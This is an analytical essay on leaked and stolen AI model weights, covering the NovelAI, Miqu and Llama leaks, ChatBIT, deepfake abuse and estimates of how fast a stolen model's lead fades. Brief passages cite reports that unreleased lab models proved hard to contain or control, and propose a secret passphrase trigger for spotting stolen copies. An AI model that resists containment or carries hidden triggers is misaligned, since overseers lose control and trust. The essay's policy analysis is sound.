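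The leaked model soon ran well on ordinary computers. According to a log on the Chinese community site novelai.dev, by 10 October the most popular free program for running Stable Diffusion worked on a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory. The next day the program gained a setting that changed its random noise, and one value brought its pictures close to those from NovelAI's paid service. Its developer had also added support for hypernetworks, small extra networks that alter a model's style, so that the program could use the leaked files. According to a report cited in the log, the founder of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had accused the developer of stealing code. The developer denied it.

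NovelAI's leak may have passed on more know-how than LLaMA's, since it included the company's code. But NovelAI also published an account of its training methods that October, so it is hard to tell which source people learned from. One of its changes was to use the output of the text encoder's second-to-last layer instead of its last. Users have to set their software to match, and the weights don't include this setting. LLaMA's first users had a similar problem with the settings in Meta's sample code.

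AiTuts traces most popular anime models back to the leak. The best known is Anything V3, which hobbyists used as a starting point for many others. They often merged several models into one, and some lost track of which ones they had used, so even people who wanted to avoid the leaked file could not be sure of doing so. When a user asked in *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base* whether one such model contained the leaked weights, its maker replied that it might, but that they had forgotten which models went into the merge.

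Unlike Meta, NovelAI sold access to its model, so its case is a better test of what a leak costs the owner. The company stayed in business. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later model that it built on SDXL, Stability AI's larger open model. By September 2024 NovelAI had published the first model's weights itself, calling it "our oldest anime model" and allowing research and personal use. NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, is a private company, so outsiders do not know how many subscribers it lost in the meantime.

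### Miqu, a laboratory's stopgap

On about 28 January 2024, someone calling themselves Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-weight model on Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. Users suspected that it came from Mistral. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had its whole cluster of chips, to start work quickly with a few customers. The training finished on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released its first model.

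Meta had published Llama 2 on 18 July, so Mistral had at most 71 days. To pretrain a model of that size on the 1.8 trillion tokens used for Llama 2, it would have needed

6 × (69 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ operations.

At the speed Meta achieved with LLaMA-65B, that is about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or nearly four months on 500 chips. Newer chips would have shortened this, but Mistral was also training its 7-billion-weight model that summer. Starting from Llama 2 probably gave it a large model to show customers at least a couple of months earlier. For a laboratory that could pretrain, saving time may have mattered more than saving on chip costs.

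The Decoder reported that in early community tests the stopgap model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most measures, and that it came second to GPT-4 in one benchmark. Mensch nevertheless called it old and did not ask for its removal. In a comment on the Hugging Face page, he suggested only that the person who posted it "might consider attribution".

Miqu Dev had posted only a compressed version, with about five bits per weight, which was enough to run the model but awkward for further training. Featherless' *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) dates a 16-bit conversion to 30 January. The conversion could not restore the precision lost to rounding, but standard training software could use it. Featherless' *NeverSleep/MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) dates an experimental fine-tuned version to the following day.

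Much of what hobbyists did next involved no training at all. wolfram, in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, describes making a larger model by stacking three overlapping blocks of Miqu's 80 layers: the first 40, the middle 40 and the last 40. The result has 120 layers and about 103 billion weights, half as many again as the original. Another hobbyist made Midnight Miqu by blending Miqu with Midnight Rose, an earlier role-play model. If u and v are matching sets of weights from the two models and Ω is the angle between them, the blend is

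w = [sin((1 − t)Ω) × u + sin(tΩ) × v] / sin Ω,

where t sets the balance from all u (0) to all v (1). Plain averaging would shrink the weights when the two sets point in different directions, and this formula avoids that. Blending worked because both models descended from Llama 2, so their weights were still similar enough to combine. The Google memo had predicted that improvements would build up in this way, and here they did, but only within one family of models.

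Midnight Miqu's maker designed it for role-play and storytelling and had not tested it on anything else. Miqu's ability to handle long texts made it better suited to long stories. Some users remained fond of it, and Featherless' *dchh88/Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2026) lists a copy of a later version uploaded in April 2026, more than two years after the leak. But use seems to have been modest. On the hosting site Replicate, spuuntries' *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf* shows 14,100 runs in total, and the page for the 103-billion-weight version later showed 28 downloads in a month. Meta released a new 70-billion-weight model, Llama 3, less than three months after the leak.

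The leaked Miqu file had no licence, and users disagreed about what that meant. *miquliz 120b GGUF* warned people to use the model at their own risk. Wolfram, a hobbyist, argued that nobody can hold copyright in numbers produced by a machine, so no one could restrict their use. A company planning to sell a product would need a firmer basis than one hobbyist's opinion, which helps explain why the visible models built on Miqu came from individuals.

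### The 405-billion-weight Llama

In July 2024 a copy of Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, leaked shortly before its official release on 23 July. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reports that the copy was almost 820 GB and came from a Hugging Face repository. That size matches 405 billion weights at two bytes each, so this was the full-precision model. Downloading it over a 100-megabit connection would take about 18 hours, which left little time before the official release. Running it required at least eleven data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each.

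The leaked Llama-3-405B file was by far the most expensive in the table. thezvi's *Llama Llama-3-405B?* gives its training computation as 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,000 chips, about 70 times as much as LLaMA-65B. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, training it would have cost about $65 million. The leak still had almost no value, because anyone who could use the model could wait a day and get it legally. In August 2022, 4chan users reportedly also got hold of Stable Diffusion before its release and used it to make fake pornographic images of celebrities, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*.

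The official release gave everyone a strong model, but others soon overtook it. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranked the model second of the 67 that Epoch tracked at its release and 169th of 248 by 2026. Even someone who had stolen the file months before the release would have had an outdated model before long.

### Code leaks reported in 2026

In March 2026, a packaging error led Anthropic to publish 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Around the same time, it accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities, as OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) summarises. Neither incident gave outsiders the weights. A competitor could study the leaked code to see how Claude Code directs the model, but would still need Claude or another model to run the software.

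The music company Suno confirmed that an intruder had obtained some of its source code in 2025. Suno described the code as outdated, but Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* says it reportedly revealed how the company had collected millions of songs for training. A competitor might learn from such code how to build a training set, though it could not use the code to generate songs. That knowledge is close to what RAND means by algorithmic insight. Leaked code could also embarrass its owner more than leaked weights would, since record companies want to know where the songs came from.

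### ChatBIT and other military research

A licence can deter a company with lawyers and customers, but Meta has little power to enforce one against a foreign army. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report from November 2024, describes a model called ChatBIT. Six researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight Llama model to gather intelligence and answer military questions, although Meta's licence forbade military use and espionage. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army.

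ChatBIT may have been built on the model that leaked. Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also links ChatBIT to Llama 2, but cites the first LLaMA's paper and its one trillion tokens of training text. If the base was the first LLaMA, the researchers probably used an unofficial copy, since Meta is unlikely to have approved them, but they could simply have downloaded Llama 2.

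Headlines stated that ChatBIT was about 90% as capable as GPT-4. The figure actually belongs to Vicuna-13B and comes from its makers' informal comparison with ChatGPT. The ChatBIT researchers reported beating Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. In its simplest form, ROUGE is

(words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer) / (words in the reference answer).

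If the reference is "the laboratory develops drones", the answer "the laboratory never develops drones" gets a perfect score. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues will use more of the expected words. Cheung also describes a question about a US Army laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna did not, but one example chosen by ChatBIT's makers is weak evidence.

The researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, and questioned what it could have achieved. Her comparison is not entirely fair, since LIMA needed only 1,000 examples. But the Berkeley imitation experiments also suggest that such training adds little broad ability. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do or whether anyone had put it into service.

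Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. It also argued that one outdated model was irrelevant given China's own spending on AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model*. Days later Meta backed the use of Llama for US national security, although its licence banned military applications (Fortune, 2024). Until then the ban had mainly restrained American contractors, who were likely to obey it.

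Other Chinese defence researchers used Llama 2 in simulations. A group at the aircraft maker AVIC had the language model choose general settings for jamming enemy radar while a smaller program made moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the simulation's reward score by 25–31%. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO used the 70-billion-weight version to direct simulated troops. Police researchers also studied using Llama to summarise reports and classify incidents.

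China's armed forces could have paid to train a substitute for Meta's weights. Pretraining Llama 2's largest model would have cost about $3.5 million at 2023 prices, and LLaMA-13B about a tenth of that. By November 2023 they could also have used 01.AI's Yi. Like the Stanford students who made Alpaca, the ChatBIT team probably could not have trained a base model, but the state behind the team would have lost little without Meta's weights.

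*ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a July 2025 RSIS commentary, criticised international bodies for paying too little attention to the military use of open models, especially in Asia. Chinese companies now lead in open weights, so a Chinese military laboratory starting such a project would have little reason to choose an American model. If it used a Chinese model instead, Meta's licence would not apply.

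### Abuse by people who could not train a model

Individuals who want to do harm are in a very different position from a state. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, soon after LLaMA leaked, a 4chan user named Alfredo Ortega connected the 13-billion-weight version to the chat service Discord, where people prompted it to write hate speech. Ortega described the copy as a legitimate download. Whether it was legitimate or leaked, Meta could not switch it off the way a company can shut down an account on its own service.

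The clearest recent evidence concerns fake sexual images of real people, which are illegal in many countries. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines such material on 4chan and finds that open models dominate. Stable Diffusion and SDXL accounted for 42.4% of the images the researchers class as scene synthesis, and Flux, another open model, for 15.3%. Wan, an open video model, accounted for 66.5% of the videos. Users can run all of these models privately, without a company's filters or records.

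Hardly any of these people could have trained an image or video model. Without a published model, they would have had to look for a service willing to produce such material, and any service they tried could have refused them or reported them to the police. The weights have also stayed useful to them for much longer than to most developers, because a person who wants a convincing fake photograph has little reason to replace a model that already makes one. In a study published in 2026, Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, and SDXL, released in 2023, were still the most common source of these images.

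## How far a public release can stand in for theft

The leaked LLaMA weights, like openly released ones, ended up where anyone could download them. A state or company that stole weights would more likely keep them to itself, and there is hardly any public evidence about what happens in that case. Open releases can serve as a guide to theft only if a thief gets roughly what a downloader gets, can use it about as well, and has much the same alternatives.

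### What a thief lacks

When Moonshot published Kimi K3, it also released a technical report and the main software used to train it, according to Xinhua. Other companies wrote instructions for running the model on their chips and software. A thief might have only the weights, and has nobody to ask for help. A participant in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be* recalled that getting Google's open model Gemma to run properly had taken a fair amount of work, even though people had a paper describing it and a program to start from, though a faulty one. LLaMA's first users got poor results until someone published better settings.

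These problems would hold back an individual much more than a state, which can hire engineers and would probably steal some of the code too. The policy researcher Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that different companies' models are broadly similar in design. Software written for open models might therefore run a stolen one after some changes.

Someone who downloads open weights can also expect a better model to be released before long, while a thief may not get a second chance to steal one. Banerjee suggests that a laboratory would tighten its security after a theft. However, Banerjee would not be surprised if thieves had many chances, because security is hard.

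A thief can ignore licences but has to hide the theft. Cursor and Harvey could build products on Kimi, hire outside help and eventually name their base model. A company using stolen weights could do none of this safely. Banerjee proposes that developers train a model to react to a secret passphrase, so they could test a suspicious service for a stolen copy. Evidence from commercial users is therefore a poor guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights. Evidence from people who never meant to sell anything, such as ChatBIT's makers, is more useful.

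Release and theft are most alike in that the owner cannot control the copies other people hold. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but could not have recalled its open model gpt-oss-120b. An owner likewise cannot monitor a stolen copy or switch it off. Studies of how people misuse open models are therefore a fairly good guide to how someone might misuse a stolen one.

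### When a secret copy gives an edge

A public release gives nobody an advantage over a rival who downloads the same file. A stolen copy kept secret might give the thief an advantage, but only if rivals cannot get the same ability elsewhere. If the owner sells access to the model, rivals can pay to use it. The thief still avoids the fees and the owner's monitoring, and can fine-tune the model freely. These benefits matter a great deal to someone the owner would refuse to serve, but much less to an ordinary company.

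The advantage is larger if the owner has not released the model at all. Banerjee thinks a thief might find a state willing to pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but doubts they are worth that much and expects interest only from countries racing to build human-level AI. Every sale would also make the copy less exclusive.

### The limit set by free models

Banerjee's main reason for doubt is that a thief could have used an open model instead. A stolen model is worth only its advantage over the best free one, for as long as that advantage lasts. Let u be the benefit per month from the stolen model, f(t) the benefit from the best free model t months after the theft, and L the number of months until the free model catches up. The value of the theft is then at most

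V = ∫₀ᴸ [u − f(t)] dt.

If a stolen model's advantage over the best free one starts at a per month and shrinks steadily to zero over L months, the advantage is worth aL/2 in total. If a model is at first worth $10 million a month more than the best free one and loses that lead in four months, stealing it is worth $20 million minus the cost of the theft, even if the model cost hundreds of millions to train. For comparison, Brundage mentions a reported cost of around a billion dollars for Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.

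The formula suits office work and programming, where a slightly worse model is slightly less useful. It suits other purposes less well. For example, someone who needs a model that can break into a particular system gains nothing from one that almost can, and they keep whatever they take with a capable model during those four months. Brundage adds that some models will be trained on very sensitive data or used for very sensitive work, and that no free model can replace them.

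Still, attackers can already do a lot with open models, without stealing one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu. The model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

### How far behind open models were in 2026

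The limit depends on L, which several groups have tried to measure. Epoch AI's most recent general estimate, from May 2026, uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

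This is a lenient test. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of resampled results. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI calculates elsewhere, and at that rate 8 points take

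8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Six or seven months is therefore probably a better estimate of how long a free model takes to match a stolen one fully.

Estimates for particular skills are similar or longer. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tests. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, counting the days open models took to match scores closed models had already achieved.

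| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Clark | Cybersecurity, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
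| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared after the period Epoch studied. In July it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which put it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 twelve weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concluded that the gap had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

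Others thought K3 less exceptional. thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. The Decoder reported that K3 was far behind the leading models in an independent British test of cyber skills, and in mathematics.

Moonshot then trained K3 further and announced the result, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 44 and K3.1 Pro 55 on a newer version of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists K3.1 Pro fourth of 215 models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of it, at 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, so Artificial Analysis' list may count versions of one model separately. No earlier model with open or soon-to-be-open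 weights had come so close to the top.

K3.1 Pro did worse on other measures. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 38.1 on scientific computing tasks, against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. When people used the models for over 17,500 long tasks of their own, K3.1 Pro came first among open models but thirteenth overall, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026), a Chinese news report. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index by 4 December. The article gives its score as 46 to 47 instead of 55, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had revised the index again. If the article is right, a three-point gap had roughly quadrupled in six weeks, so a launch-day ranking is a poor measure of how long a lead lasts.

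Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. Epoch warns that these models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers try harder to raise public scores. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals and so exaggerate the gap.

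### The gap in 2023

The LLaMA leak is a poor model for the theft of a frontier system, because LLaMA was not a frontier system. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 38 times as many as LLaMA-65B. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scores 126, and the largest Llama 2 model, released four months after GPT-4, scores 113. The first LLaMA would presumably score lower.

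Good open models took a long time to close that gap. 01.AI's Yi-34B, released in November 2023, scores 117, and Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scores 121. Someone who had stolen GPT-4 in March 2023 would still have been ahead of people using Mixtral 8x22B more than a year later. OpenAI's paying customers had little reason to want the LLaMA model that people downloaded in March 2023.

The LLaMA leak shows what a modest model was worth to people who had nothing as good, so it understates what a stolen frontier model would have been worth at the time. Kimi K3 is a better stand-in for a frontier model that its owner already sells, because it was only months behind the best models on sale.

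### How quickly a stolen model loses value

Progress reduces the value of a file even if nobody publishes a free equivalent. If the cost of matching a model falls by a factor of r each year, the share of the original cost left after t years is

r⁻ᵗ.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, about 19% of the original computation is needed after 18 months (3^(−1.5) ≈ 0.19). If chip prices stayed the same, a model that took $100 million of chip time to train could then be matched for about $19 million.

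In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That implies a halving every

12 × ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 3.2 months.

| Time since the theft | Computation needed to train an equal model | Price of getting the same benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 69% | 43% |
| 12 months | 33% | 8% |
| 18 months | 19% | 2% |

The two rates measure different things. The threefold rate is for training and is based on language models from 2012 to 2023. It matters to an organisation that could train a replacement and knows the newer methods, some of which may be secret. It excludes the cost of staff and failed experiments, and changes in chip prices.

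The 13-fold rate measures the fall in the price of using a model. Prices fall because chips and software improve, smaller models come to match older, larger ones, and sellers compete. A thief who keeps running the stolen model benefits from better chips and software but not from the smaller models. If a task cost $1 at the time of the theft, other people could get the same result for about two cents 18 months later. The thief might then find it cheaper to rent a newer model than to run the stolen one. Multiplying the two rates would double-count the improvements in method that both include.

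The price figure is also an average over very different cases. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that prices fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

A stolen model keeps all its abilities, so both rates describe a fall in what others would have to pay for an equal one. As long as companies keep publishing good models, that price can drop much faster than training costs do. Four months after a theft, training an equal model would still take 69% of the original computation, but by Epoch's lenient test a free one would already exist.

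Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 100 days after those of Kimi K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computer tasks, Artificial Analysis measured 13% for K3 and 67% for K3.1 Pro. The gain came from further post-training. Someone who had stolen K3 instead of downloading it would have needed to match that work within 100 days to stay ahead of people using the free weights.

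### Models that laboratories have not released

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the strongest models could be released safely. Epoch says unreleased models are one reason its estimate may be too low. A thief who broke into a laboratory would presumably take its best model rather than one that customers could already rent.

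Even a moderate internal lead would make theft much more valuable. If free models improve at a steady rate, a model that is L months ahead of them starts with an advantage proportional to L and gradually loses it over L months, so its total value is proportional to L². Suppose that open models are four months behind the public frontier and that a laboratory's internal model is six months ahead of it. Stealing the internal model would give the thief a ten-month lead over open models, compared with four months for a public frontier model, and would be worth (10/4)² = 6.25 times as much.

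Nobody outside the companies knows whether six months is a realistic figure, and "far more powerful" could mean many things. The thief's lead over other customers ends when the laboratory releases its internal model, so it could last longer if the laboratory holds the model back for safety reasons. Holding it back might also slow open developers' efforts to match it, because they could not train on its outputs.

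An unreleased model may also be harder to use. Axios reported that the companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. A thief would have the same trouble and would lack the developer's monitoring and experience, though a government in a hurry might accept the risk. This makes the stolen weights less valuable, but still more valuable than public comparisons imply. Those comparisons are best read as a minimum for the lead a thief could gain.

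### Models that can do research

RAND's distinction between weights and algorithmic insights is clearest for a model like LLaMA, which could not do AI research. Stealing a more capable model might also give the thief algorithmic insights.

A stolen model might reveal its developer's methods when prompted, as Banerjee suggests, but only if the developer had trained it on internal documents or it had kept learning while the developer used it. Without evidence that a developer trains its models this way, this possibility is a weak reason to expect much from a stolen file.

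The model might also make new discoveries. Banerjee imagines a model that makes research five times as fast, so four months with it would produce 20 months' worth of work. This is a serious objection to the idea that free models limit the value of stolen weights, because the discoveries would remain useful after a free model had caught up.

However, the thief would also need chips to run the experiments. If experiments take up half the time of a project and the model speeds up only the other half, research as a whole goes

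1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 5) ≈ 1.7

times as fast, and four months produce less than seven months' worth. Brundage makes a related point about algorithmic secrets, which are valuable only because people use them on computing hardware to make better weights or to use weights better.

The thief could also have used a free model for the same work. K3.1 Pro's results on long programming tasks suggest that open models can already do much of the coding that research involves. If a free model made research three times as fast and the stolen one made it five times as fast, research with the stolen model would be about 1.7 times as fast as with the free one. This estimate doesn't account for time spent waiting for experiments.

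These replies are reasons to expect a smaller gain, but it could still be large for an organisation with plenty of chips, data and researchers. Such laboratories had little use for LLaMA's weights, but they might have much more reason to want a model that could improve the next one. Open releases cannot show how much such a model would be worth to a single holder, because every laboratory gets the same help at once.
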